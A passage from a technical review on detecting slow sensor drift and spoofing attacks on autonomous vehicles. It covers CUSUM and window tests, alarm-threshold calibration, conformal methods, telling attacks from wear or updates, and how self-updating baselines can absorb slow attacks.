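The combined detector scored between 94.2 and 97.4 for drift and between 67.4 and 99.5 for sudden changes. Small sudden changes were the hardest to find because each affected only one reading. The combined detector scored higher than the Kalman filter by the widest margin, 9.2 points, on the slowest drift. Van Wyk explains that a detector with a window has several chances to find a drift after missing its start.

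These comparisons need some care because the reported figures imply that the Kalman filter was scored on single readings and the network on windows. In the test with the smallest sudden changes, about 5 per cent of the readings were anomalous, but about 41 per cent of the windows contained an anomaly. F1 tends to be higher when anomalies are common, which favours the network.

The advantage still looks real for the slowest drift. The Kalman filter flagged about 23 per cent of normal readings, while the combined detector flagged 4 to 5 per cent of normal windows. But at ten windows a second, the lower rate still means about 1,600 false flags an hour.

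The network's detection rate also depended on the types of anomaly it was trained on. When van Wyk trained it only on sudden changes and tested it on all types of anomaly, it found 44 to 64 per cent of them, depending on the sensor.

Even the slowest drift was fast for a stealth attack, since the false speed grew by 1 m/s every second. An error that grew a hundred times more slowly would change by only 0.01 m/s within a one-second window. The results support using a window, but they don't show that this detector would find a drift that takes minutes.

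### Matching the test to the drift

The table below shows when each test would raise an alarm if the residual grew steadily from zero. The single-reading limit is 50 cm, the two windows use the limits calculated earlier, and CUSUM uses b = 0.10 m and τ = 1.0 m. The size of the residual at the alarm is in brackets.

| Drift speed | Single reading | 4 s window | 40 s window | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
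| 50 cm/s | 1.1 s (55 cm) | 1.1 s (55 cm) | 2.0 s (100 cm) | 0.8 s (40 cm) |
| 5 cm/s | 10 s (51 cm) | 3.6 s (18 cm) | 6.3 s (32 cm) | 4.0 s (20 cm) |
| 5 mm/s | 100 s (50 cm) | 18 s (9 cm) | 20 s (10 cm) | 26 s (13 cm) |
| 0.5 mm/s | 17 min (50 cm) | 160 s (8 cm) | 70 s (4 cm) | 220 s (11 cm) |

The times ignore noise, and the tests have different false-alarm rates. With 10 cm of independent noise, these CUSUM settings would cause a false alarm every few hours, much more often than the other tests. The table is therefore a guide to how each test responds to speed and does not rank them.

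For jumps and very fast drift, a limit on single readings or a chi-squared test is enough, and averaging helps little. For drift of a few centimetres per second, which takes a car out of its lane within seconds, CUSUM or a window of a few seconds works better. CUSUM is useful when the designer doesn't know the drift speed in advance, because large errors raise its total quickly and smaller ones still count if they exceed the allowance. It also suits attacks like FusionRipper, whose deviation can grow exponentially, because a long window would average the last few seconds with earlier, harmless readings.

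Detecting a drift of millimetres per second needs a long average or a signed CUSUM with a small allowance. Persistent noise matters most at this drift rate, because a slow bias in the map or the motion model looks the same as the attack.

To detect drift over weeks, the detector can treat each day as one sample. In the earlier example, a motorway following gap shrinks by a metre a week from 45 m and leaves its normal range after nine weeks. A signed CUSUM of the daily average, with an allowance of 1 m and a threshold of 10 m, would raise an alarm on day 19, when the gap had shrunk by 2.7 m. But daily averages are also correlated, and a week of rain or holiday traffic could shift several in a row.

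## Setting the alarm threshold

Every test described so far needs a threshold, and the designer has to satisfy two opposing requirements. The alarm has to come early enough for the car to stop before it reaches the harm limit, which calls for a low threshold. A low threshold also causes more false alarms in normal driving. A designer can look for a setting that satisfies both in six steps:

1. Work out the latest useful alarm from the harm limit, the drift speed and the stopping time.
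2. Decide how many false alarms are tolerable, per hour or per trip.
3. Record residuals on attack-free drives, group them by operating context and reserve some whole drives for testing.
4. Choose the allowance b from the smallest error the detector has to catch.
5. Raise the threshold τ until the false-alarm rate on the other drives is low enough.
6. Replay the reserved drives, with and without simulated drift. Count the false alarms and compare the deviation at each true alarm with the latest useful one.

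If the sixth step leads to a new setting, the designer needs to test it on fresh drives, because the old ones influenced the choice.

### How many false alarms are tolerable

At ten samples per second, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per sample gives 360 false-alarm samples an hour. Even if many of them occur together, passengers would notice the interruptions.

For a fleet, starting from the number of alarms that staff can investigate is easier. If 1,000 vehicles each drive 10 hours a day and the operator accepts one false alarm a day across the fleet, each vehicle must average 10,000 driving hours between false alarms. At ten samples per second, that is one false alarm in 360 million samples.

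Attacks are also likely to be rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one trip in 100,000 is under attack, and the detector catches 99 per cent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per trip. Ten million trips would include 100 attacks and produce 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real. Catching the one missed attack would hardly change this share, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise it to about 9 per cent. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms cause alert fatigue and erode trust in a system.

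Several detectors in one car must share a single limit on false alarms. *CANet* (2019), which monitors signals on a vehicle's internal network, sets each signal's threshold so that 99.99 per cent of normal errors fall below it, and flags a sample if any signal's error exceeds its threshold. At ten samples per second, this rule would falsely flag 3.6 samples an hour with one signal and about 72 with 20 independent signals. According to the paper, the rule suits only a limited number of signals and may need refinement for use in vehicles.

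### Tuning CUSUM to a false-alarm rate

For CUSUM, many combinations of b and τ give the same false-alarm rate. A smaller b lets the detector respond to smaller errors, but needs a larger τ to keep that rate. A common starting point is to set b halfway between the average input in normal driving and the average under the smallest error that matters. With 10 cm of noise, the average absolute residual is about 8 cm normally and about 12 cm under a steady 10 cm error, so b would be 10 cm.

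Murguia and Ruths give a method for calculating τ once b is fixed. Their detector adds up z, the squared and scaled residual, so their b has no unit and must exceed the number of measured quantities, which is the average of z without an attack. The method treats the running total as a Markov chain, a process whose next value depends only on its current value and chance:

1. Pick a trial τ and divide the range from zero to τ into narrow bands, with one extra state for an alarm.
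2. For each band, use the distribution of z to calculate the probability that the next sample moves the total to each other band or to an alarm. If the total is 3 and b is 4, for example, a z of 6 moves it to 5.
3. Put the probabilities of moving between bands into a matrix R and calculate (I − R)⁻¹**1**, where I is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of ones. The first entry of the result is the average number of samples from a total of zero to a false alarm, known as the average run length.
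4. Divide 1 by the average run length to get the false-alarm rate per sample. If it is too high, raise τ, and if it is too low, reduce τ. Halving the search range each time soon gives the right value.

In their simulated reactor with three measurements, the lowest target false-alarm rate was 2 per cent per sample. With b 5 per cent above its minimum, the method gave τ = 12.3 and the simulated rate was 1.96 per cent. With b at twice its minimum, τ was 4.1 and the rate was 2.02 per cent. The method was less accurate for high targets. When the target was 25 per cent, the simulated rate was 20 per cent.

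Even 2 per cent would mean 720 false-alarm samples an hour in the car, so the fleet target is far outside the range they tested. The same approach works for a detector that adds up |r|, but the second step uses a different distribution. The table gives approximate results for lateral residuals with 10 cm of independent, normally distributed noise, ten samples per second and b = 0.10 m. The last two columns give the deviation at the alarm, ignoring noise. The bottom row gives the latest useful alarm calculated earlier for a car at 25 m/s.

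| Threshold τ | Average time between false alarms | Drift of 5 cm/s | Drift of 10 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 10 seconds | 15 cm | 17 cm |
| 1.0 m | 3 hours | 20 cm | 24 cm |
| 1.9 m | 12,000 hours | 24 cm | 30 cm |
| Latest useful alarm | – | 49 cm | 18 cm |

Raising τ by 10 cm multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.5. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.9 m therefore meets the fleet target, while the slower drift gets only 4 cm further before the alarm. But the only threshold in the table that catches the faster drift in time gives a false alarm every ten seconds.

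The figure of 12,000 hours holds only if the noise is independent from one time step to the next. If a motion model is wrong by 20 cm throughout a bend, the total passes 1.9 m after two seconds, so one such bend a day would make false alarms far more frequent than calculated. The calculation therefore gives only a first value of τ, which the designer has to check on recorded drives.

### Thresholds from normal scores

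In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) describe SelfOracle, a monitor that reconstructs images from a car's camera using an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input. A large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar scene. They fitted a gamma distribution, which covers only positive values and has a long upper tail, to the errors from normal driving. They then set the threshold so that an error drawn from this distribution would exceed it with a chosen probability.

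In one example, the fitted distribution has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. For a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is about 0.065. SelfOracle compares the average error over recent frames with the threshold to stop one odd image from causing an alarm.

In simulations with a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the best version of the detector raised false alarms in 4.6 per cent of three-second windows under the training conditions. Under changed light and weather, it raised false alarms in 11.9 per cent of windows and caught 77 per cent of the episodes in which the car crashed or left the road. Lowering the target to 1 per cent reduced false alarms under the changed conditions to 5.2 per cent, but the detector then caught only 56 per cent of the episodes.

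The close match between 4.6 and 5 per cent may be partly luck. The target applies to single frames, but the measured rate applies to windows of 30 frames, which are flagged if any frame exceeds the threshold. Averaging makes alarms rarer and the longer windows make them more common, so the two effects may have roughly cancelled out.

*MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that alters a camera image in a way that should have a known effect on steering. Mirroring the image, for example, should reverse the steering command. Some of the monitor's scores did not fit any standard distribution, so the researchers set the threshold at the highest score from seven normal laps by a small robot car, plus 10 per cent. None of the five checks raised a false alarm in 30 further laps of the same circuit. On a second circuit, which they had not used to set the threshold, the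 mirror check raised three false alarms, about one lap in ten.

The 10 per cent margin is simple but does not give an expected false-alarm rate. If all laps are comparable, the next lap has a one-in-eight chance of scoring higher than all of the previous seven. The margin lowers that chance, but how much depends on the unknown shape of the upper tail of the score distribution.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) again used the gamma distribution and tried thresholds that should exceed between 95 and 99.999 per cent of normal scores. One monitor worked best at 95 per cent and another at 99.9 per cent, so a good level for one isn't always good for another. The normal data came from a single run for each of three sets of tests. A single run contains hardly any scores as high as the 99.999 per cent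 threshold, so that threshold depends almost entirely on the fitted curve.

### Conformal calibration

Newer work often uses conformal prediction, which ranks the normal scores instead of fitting a curve to them. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, used it to detect false data from street counters. For n normal scores and a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score with this rank, counting from the smallest and rounding up:

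rank = (1 − α)(n + 1)

With 199 scores and α = 1 per cent, the threshold is the 198th-lowest score, which is the second highest. The false-alarm rate is at most 1 per cent for any score distribution, provided the old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order.

Consecutive residuals from a car resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable. One remedy is to use a single score per trip. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does this for robot arms, taking the highest smoothed score from each run and using those maxima to set the threshold. For a car, the score could be the highest CUSUM total of the trip. This gives a false-alarm rate per trip and allows for errors that persist within a trip. The paper warns that the false-alarm guarantee doesn't strictly hold once hardware wears, sensors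 drift or conditions change.

The method requires at least 99 trips for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores. A rate of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 trips. If each trip lasts an hour, the fleet target of one false alarm in 10,000 hours requires at least 9,999.

With little data, the "+ 1" in the formula also matters. With 20 runs and α = 5 per cent, the correct threshold is the highest score, which a new run has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding. Without the correction, the threshold could be the second-highest score, and the false-alarm rate would be 2 in 21, nearly twice the target. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits this correction and therefore describes its error level as approximate.

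Robot-WATCHDOG and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) use thresholds that change during a task, so the same score can be normal at one stage and suspicious at another. This could suit a shuttle bus on a fixed route, with a separate threshold for each stretch of road. Most car trips don't have matching stages, so it is better to vary their thresholds by operating context.

All of these methods need attack-free normal data. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify that the data is attack-free, and that an attacker with access to the archive can undermine the guarantee before the detector runs. They cite Islam and colleagues, who attacked the process of learning the threshold. The detector built by Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues adjusts α as it runs to cope with seasonal change. In a car, a patient attacker could exploit this adjustment, as with the self-adjusting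 GPS detector described earlier. It is therefore safer to adjust the threshold only after an independent reference has confirmed the new data.

The length of the clean record also limits how well a detector can catch drift across many trips. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves that no detector that limits the probability of a false alarm for any kind of normal data is certain to catch every change that starts at a fixed time, however long it runs. Suppose an attack shortens a car's following distance after its tenth trip. Later trips add data about the new distance but not the old one, so the whole record differs in only ten trips from that of a car that has always followed closely. Recording more clean trips before the car enters service would help more than waiting longer afterwards.

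### One threshold or several

A single threshold for all driving is easy to calibrate, but its false alarms concentrate where the residuals are noisiest. In the invented example below, 10 per cent of driving is in snow, and the designer wants a limit on single readings that triggers a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of samples.

| | Dry road | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the residual | 5 cm | 15 cm |
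| Global limit | 39 cm | 39 cm |
| False-alarm rate with the global limit | Almost zero | 1% |
| Limit for this context | 16 cm | 49 cm |
| False-alarm rate with this limit | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The global limit meets the target false-alarm rate on average but fails in both contexts. In snow it produces ten times the intended rate of false alarms, and on a dry road it lets an attacker push the residual to 39 cm instead of 16 cm. A conformal guarantee that applies only to all conditions combined can have the same failures within individual conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) found only one conformal method aimed at adverse driving conditions, and that method's results combine all conditions.

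Setting a separate threshold for each context takes much more data. With the 180 contexts from the earlier driving profile, conformal thresholds that flag 0.1 per cent of clean trips would require about 180,000 clean trips, spread evenly across the contexts. A practical compromise is to divide each residual by the usual standard deviation for its context and use one threshold for all contexts. Both context limits in the table are 3.3 standard deviations. Estimating a standard deviation takes far less data than estimating the highest score in a thousand, but the compromise works only if large errors are about equally common in each context after scaling.

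### What zero false alarms shows

If the false-alarm rate is p per trip and trips are independent, the probability of n trips without a false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test of n trips produces no false alarms, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent, which is roughly 3/n. The limit is about 3 per cent for the 98 night-time segments of Shen and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, and almost 10 per cent per lap for the 30 clean laps in the MarMot test.

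The same calculation shows how long a test has to be. To support a claimed rate of 0.1 per cent per trip, a detector has to complete about 3,000 trips without a false alarm. To support a claimed average of 10,000 hours between false alarms, it needs about 30,000 hours without a false alarm, or about 47,000 if one occurs. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving 10 hours a day could collect 30,000 hours in three days with the detector running silently. But those three days might all be dry, and cars on the same street encounter the same map errors, so the hours are not fully independent. A longer test that covers every season would provide much stronger evidence.

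### When no setting meets both requirements

For the faster drift in the CUSUM table, an alarm must come by 18 cm to be useful, but the setting that meets the fleet target raises it at 30 cm. Lowering the threshold τ would give the operator too many false alarms, and moving the harm limit would make the alarm count as timely without reducing the danger.

Slowing down helps because the car needs less time to stop. At 15 m/s, with the same deceleration of 4 m/s², the latest useful alarm moves from 18 to 43 cm, so the existing setting is early enough. The operator could impose a lower speed limit where residuals are noisy. A more precise reference also helps. If it halves the noise, the designer can halve b and τ without changing the false-alarm rate. The alarm then comes at 19 cm, which is only just too late at 25 m/s.

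Some roads are too narrow for either requirement to be met. Shen and colleagues set b at 0.6 m, which covers the normal difference between their two measurements, and τ at 0.1 m. These add up to 0.7 m, the offset at which a car on the highway touches the lane line. On the narrow local road in the FusionRipper study, a car touches the line at only 0.295 m. A detector with such noisy residuals can't protect a car on that road, even at walking pace.

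The designer could add a second reference or use the lower threshold only for a mild response, such as a small reduction in speed. If neither is enough, the operator should keep automated driving off that road or openly document that the detector doesn't cover that drift there.

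## Separating attacks from ordinary changes in driving

An alarm does not show whether an attacker or something ordinary, such as worn tyres or a new software version, has changed the driving. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) points out that existing statistical tests for changes in data cannot tell a real change from one an attacker has faked. Someone has to look for the cause, and the best clues are when the change began, where it appears and which other vehicles share it.

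### Patterns that innocent causes leave

| Cause | Over time | Where it appears | Across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software update | A step at installation | Wherever the car uses the changed function | Every car with the new version |
| Tyre wear | Slow, over months, until someone fits new tyres | Everywhere | Each car according to its mileage |
| Sensor misalignment | Slow, or a step after a knock or repair | Everywhere, often larger for distant objects | One car |
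| Load | A step between trips, steady within a trip | Mainly braking, acceleration and hills | Cars with similar loads |
| Weather | Comes and goes | The affected area | All cars in the area |
| New route | Starts with the first trip on the route | That route only | All cars that use the route |

A change that matches one of these patterns is less suspicious, but it could still be an attack, because an attacker could start on the day of an update. A change that matches none of them deserves more attention. An example is a drift that affects a single car, began between two services and appears only on some trips.

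The size of the residual can also help separate attacks from ordinary wear. As a tyre's tread wears from 8 to 2 mm, the radius of a typical wheel shrinks by about 2 per cent. The wheel then turns more often per kilometre, so a speed calculated from wheel rotation is about 2 per cent too high. That error is 0.5 m/s at 25 m/s but only 0.1 m/s at 5 m/s, so an error that stays at 0.5 m/s in slow traffic has some other cause.

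Misaligned sensors are better identified by how their error changes with distance. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) lists vibration, repeated heating and cooling, and mounting tolerances as reasons why sensors shift from their calibrated positions. If a LiDAR has turned by half a degree, an object 100 m away appears 87 cm to one side, but one 10 m away is only 9 cm off. A false GPS position with a 40 cm error shifts the car by that amount relative to everything on the map, near or far.

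Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026) use this effect in *FlowCalib* to find a misaligned LiDAR without any other sensor. Stationary objects should appear to move in a way that matches the car's motion, but a rotated LiDAR adds a sideways error that shrinks as the car approaches them. The researchers tested the method by adding errors of 0.5 to 5 degrees to recorded data. *RLCNet* (2025), which compares LiDAR, radar and cameras with each other, reports detecting shifts as small as 0.08 degrees and 1.6 cm.

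A heavy load can look like sensor misalignment. If luggage lowers the back of a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase by 3 cm, every sensor on the body tilts by about 0.6 degrees. This tilt disappears when someone unloads the car, whereas misalignment from a bent bracket remains.

New routes are harder to recognise from the residuals alone. In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist describe a system trained in city traffic that must then recognise animals and fallen trees in the countryside. They measured how much new images differed statistically from the training images, and found that this distance was related to how accurately a neural network classified the objects. A car could use such a measure to recognise unfamiliar surroundings. But they set no threshold for the distance, and the method was too slow to use while driving. They also took both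 sets of images from the same collection, so they didn't test a move from city to country.

Several causes can also act together, such as a slightly turned camera in heavy rain. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, treat such combinations as a separate category, alongside hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults. They also released a program that can add 94 kinds of fault to recorded camera, LiDAR and radar data at four levels of severity. A designer could use it to measure how often ordinary faults trigger an attack detector.

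### An order for the investigation

The investigation starts once the car is safe. The operator should copy the car's records first, because the car may overwrite them and an intruder may alter them. The checks can then follow this order:

1. Compare independent sensors to find out whether the car really drives differently or only one measurement has changed.
2. Compare the start of the change with the dates of software updates, map updates, repairs and tyre changes.
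3. Compare the car with peer vehicles that run the same software on the same roads.
4. Read the network records for unexpected messages, remote connections or new devices.
5. Check the integrity of the software, settings and maps against trusted copies.

The first three checks use data that a fleet operator usually already has, and they can explain most innocent changes. The last two look for traces of an intruder and need more expertise, although a quick integrity check can run at any time.

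Suppose a shuttle bus's lane camera shows that the bus has moved 8 cm to the left over a month, while its computed position is still in the middle of the lane. To check the camera, staff park the bus exactly in the centre of a marked bay. If the camera still shows 8 cm, it has moved, but if it shows zero, the camera is right and the computed position was probably wrong on the road. A map error is unlikely, because there was no update that month and other shuttles on the route show no shift. The network records may show that the GPS positions moved away from the LiDAR positions, or that an unknown device was sending position messages. Staff can't rule out an attack by checking the shuttle's GPS in the depot, because a false signal on the road may not be present there.

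The effect of a misalignment on object detection depends on which sensor has moved. Tahiraj and colleagues compared a LiDAR turned by 3 degrees with a camera turned by 3 degrees the other way. The disagreement between the sensors was identical, but object detection got far worse when the LiDAR was the one turned. Many automatic calibration methods always correct the LiDAR, which can worsen the problem if the camera has moved.

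The fourth check can be slow if analysts have to read everything. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a partly automatic method for systems that manage solar panels, batteries and other small energy sources. The method starts from the program variable that holds the abnormal measurement and traces the data back to where it entered the program and forward to the commands it influenced. It then compares the events along that path with known patterns of faults and attacks. In a car, analysts could start from the lane offset and trace it back to the sensors and forward to the steering. The evidence is five case studies, none involving vehicles, and one of them explores how the method can reach the wrong conclusion.

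Analysts also shouldn't stop at the first component that looks wrong. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on finding the causes of failures in autonomous heavy vehicles, cites a study of 221 bugs in robot software in which failures often involved several components, even when the repair changed only one file.

### What attacks looked like on small cars

It would save time if each attack left a recognisable signature in the car's records. Nguyen and colleagues looked for such signatures in the hardware experiments described at the beginning, which ran each attack ten times. They measured how far steering departed from normal in the car's own steering units, how long the computer took to process each image, and how many images it processed per second.

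| Attack | Steering deviation | Processing time | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – | – |
| Altered steering commands | 0.72 | +2% | Almost unchanged |
| Lane lines projected onto the road | 0.27 | −7% | +4% |
| Camera image replaced by an artificial one | 0.34 | +9% | −1% |
| Image changes computed in many steps | 0.42 | +3,360% | −69% |
| Dropped camera frames | 0.08 | +25% | −75% |

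The signatures distinguish timing interference from false images or commands fairly well, but the differences within these two groups are less clear. The projected lines and the replaced images had similar effects, and the steering deviation under altered commands varied between trials by as much as its average.

The study has a larger gap, which is that it did not test whether ordinary faults produce the same signatures as attacks. The researchers kept the light within 5 per cent and inspected the track before each session. A misaligned camera would probably also cause a steady steering error at a normal frame rate, and an overheated computer could also slow image processing. An analyst can therefore use the signatures to decide where to look, but not to determine whether there was an attacker.

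The attacks were also sudden, and altered commands caused about 40 times the normal steering deviation. Nguyen and colleagues did not test a detector and left slow attacks to future work. Ordinary conditions also made the signatures less distinct, since low light changed them and normal steering varied more above 3 m/s.

### Combining behaviour monitoring with software fingerprints

The design by Tsai and colleagues covers two of the checks in the investigation. They tested its behaviour monitor and its software fingerprints separately on a small research car.

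To test the behaviour monitor, researchers shone a laser into the car's depth camera. The best of seven classifiers found 89 per cent of the attack samples, and 80 per cent of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that it flagged about 22 per cent of normal samples. In a further test to choose a threshold, the same type of classifier flagged only 4 per cent of 3,893 normal samples and missed none of 13,902 attack samples. The first result is probably the better guide because it covers all 88,976 samples. The classifiers had learned from examples of this attack, so neither result shows how well they would detect an unfamiliar one.

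To test the fingerprints, the researchers changed the files and settings of the object-recognition software while the car was driving, five times in each test condition. The car recalculated the fingerprints every one, three or five seconds and detected every change. Detection took 0.03 seconds in one run, but this is unlikely to be typical, because even with a check every second, detecting a change made at a random moment would take half a second on average.

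Used together, the two parts could narrow down the cause of an alarm, although nobody has tested the combinations below.

| Driving | Fingerprints | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Match | False sensor data, sensor fault, weather, load, or tampering that left the files intact |
| Changed | Differ | Tampering, or an update missing from the records |
| Normal | Differ | Unrecorded update, or tampering that has had no effect yet |

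A legitimate update also changes the fingerprints, so the operator has to replace the trusted values with each release. If an attacker has altered the official release, its fingerprints will match the new trusted values, so a file can pass the check as the approved version and still be unsafe.

### How an updating baseline absorbs an attack

Tyre wear and software changes alter how a car drives, and the baseline can be updated automatically to match. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes blind updating, which happens continuously, from informed updating, which happens only when there is a sign that the data has changed. Blind updating needs no attention, but it can hide a slow attack completely.

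In this invented example, an attack moves a car's average lane offset by 1 mm per trip. After each trip, the baseline moves 5 per cent of the way towards that trip's average offset. All values are in millimetres, and the baseline for each trip is the value before that trip's update.

| Trip | Lane offset | Updating baseline | Gap to updating baseline | Gap to frozen reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
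| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 7.2 | 12.8 | 20 |
| 51 | 51 | 32.5 | 18.5 | 51 (alarm) |
| 100 | 100 | 80.1 | 19.9 | 100 |
| 500 | 500 | 480 | 20 | 500 |

The gap between the car and the baseline stops growing at 20 mm, because the 5 per cent update then moves the baseline by 1 mm per trip, as fast as the car drifts. A limit of 50 mm on this gap never triggers an alarm, even though the car has moved half a metre after 500 trips, more than the 0.42 m harm limit for a full-size car on a local road. The same limit triggers at trip 51 if the detector compares the car with a frozen reference, a baseline that it never updates. At two trips a day, the alarm comes after less than four weeks, while the drift to half a metre takes about eight months.

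The gap settles at the drift per trip divided by the update rate. With a rate of 5 per cent and a limit of 50 mm, the detector misses any steady drift of up to 2.5 mm per trip. With a rate of 1 per cent, the gap in the example would approach 100 mm and pass the limit at trip 69. But the slower baseline would need 69 trips, instead of 14, to absorb half of a legitimate change such as the effect of new tyres.

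In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) give a mathematical analysis of the same update rule. In the worst case, an attacker who controls all the data can move the baseline by the full alarm limit every n updates, where 1/n is the update rate. With n = 20 and a limit of 50 mm, a shift of 500 mm takes 200 trips. If the baseline is the average of all past data, starting with 20 clean trips, the same shift takes at least 440,000 trips. This is much safer, but the baseline soon barely responds to legitimate changes too.

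The share of the data that the attacker controls matters even more. If that share is ν, the baseline moves on average by at most ν/(1 − ν) times the alarm limit, however long the attack lasts. This assumes that the detector accepts all the clean data and that the average of the clean data doesn't change. If 20 similar cars contribute equally to a shared baseline and an attacker controls one of them, ν is 0.05 and the baseline moves by less than 3 mm. This protection disappears if the attack reaches the whole fleet, or if a car learns only from its own trips, because an attack on that car can then influence all the data.

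Contamination doesn't always succeed, though. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied detectors that operators regularly retrain on new data that raised no alarm. They tried to make a neural network accept ten attacks in data from a real water-treatment testbed, and all ten attempts failed. But those attacks needed large changes in sensor values, which the network first had to learn to accept. In the lane example, the slow drift is itself the attack, so there is no large change to detect.

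Automatic sensor calibration could hide an attack in the same way. If the software treats a growing disagreement between two sensors as misalignment and corrects it, the correction also removes the evidence of a false signal. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* tests a safeguard that applies corrections only when confidence in them is high. Logging every correction and adding them up would also help detect attacks, because a total that keeps growing in one direction is itself a drift.

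### Updating the baseline safely

Every car should keep a fixed record of its driving from a period when independent measurements confirmed that it was driving correctly. Comparing current driving with this record reveals slow drift. A second baseline, updated over time, can adjust to ordinary changes and still reveal sudden ones. Ordinary wear will also eventually make the car's driving differ enough from the fixed record to trigger an alarm, so a person should find the cause before approving a new record.

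The working baseline also needs a limit on how far it can move in total. If it may move at most 30 mm from the frozen reference, it stops at about trip 49 in the example, and the gap then grows again and passes 50 mm at trip 81. The operator should keep the original reference after each approval, because ten approvals of 30 mm each could otherwise add up to 300 mm without anyone noticing.

Each software version needs its own baseline. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) notes that successive wireless updates leave a fleet with many software configurations, each needing its own tests. *Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* (2025) describes monitoring a vehicle's behaviour after an update, comparing problems across the fleet and keeping secure version records so the operator can return to a trusted version. It makes sense to store the matching baseline with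 each version.

A car's new baseline must not come only from its own driving after the update, or it will absorb any drift that was already there. If a car was 40 mm off before the update and the update moves unaffected cars by 15 mm in the same direction, the car will be 55 mm off. The operator should move the car's baseline by only 15 mm, so that the original 40 mm remains visible.

Statistical tests can show that an update has changed the data. Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, installed a real update on a test system for automated parking with four small driverless vehicles. They used three tests and raised an alarm only when all three agreed:

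- The Page–Hinkley test adds up departures from the old average, much like CUSUM.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distributions of values in two successive windows.
- The Mahalanobis test counts readings that are unusual in combination.

The three tests agreed about ten minutes after the update. However, they monitored the processor and memory use of seven backend services that coordinate the parking, not how the vehicles drove. The result doesn't show how quickly the tests would detect a change in lane offset or following distance.

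The study covered only one update, so it doesn't show how often all three tests would agree when there was no update. For one service, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov value was 0.148 before the update, just below the limit of 0.15, and rose to 0.223 afterwards. Requiring all three tests to agree makes false alarms rarer, but it also lets an attacker avoid detection by staying below any one of the three limits. Even a correct alarm wouldn't show whether the update was legitimate.

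After the update, the F1 score of the system's anomaly detector fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Retraining raised it to 0.65 on the new data and kept it at 0.69 on the old data. Each round of retraining used 60 per cent new and 40 per cent old data. Retraining began only when an operator started it, which is safer than updating without human review. However, the researchers used the correct answers in place of an operator's judgements, and a real operator would make mistakes.

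During retraining, the system treats every flagged anomaly as a false alarm unless an expert confirms it, which would be risky for detecting attacks. The rule is meant to keep unverified alarms out of the training, but if nobody has time to check an alarm caused by an attack, the retrained detector will classify that attack as normal. A security detector should keep unconfirmed anomalies out of its baseline.

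This review has to happen before retraining because mistakes can last. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) notes that systems that store old examples for reuse treat them as correct at every later update, so a single corrupted example keeps doing damage. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses a defence that checks each new set of data against earlier ones. For slow drift, the comparison should be with the frozen reference, because successive sets may differ by only a few millimetres.

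An attacker can still contaminate the training data when all of it is collected before training. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have studied contaminated training data much less than attempts to evade a finished detector, and that research on detectors that keep learning doesn't fully cover contamination of the original "normal" data. The operator should therefore check the first recordings as carefully as later ones, against a lane camera, a marked bay or another reference that an attacker is unlikely to have influenced.

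## Testing what can pass without an alarm

A detector can catch every attack in a test and still miss one that steers a car out of its lane, because the test may include only large, sudden attacks, which are the easiest to detect. An attacker who knows the detector can stay just below its threshold. A test should therefore measure how far an attack can move the car off course before the alarm sounds, as well as how often the alarm sounds.

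### Why a high detection rate can mislead

In their water treatment testbed, Urbina and colleagues first launched attacks that were not adapted to the detector, which kept a running total and caught them all. They then assumed an attacker who knew the detector and kept its total below the threshold. With a linear model as the baseline, this attack took less than three minutes to make the water acidic enough to damage the plant. With the best nonlinear model it took more than five, so the better model delayed the attack but did not stop it.

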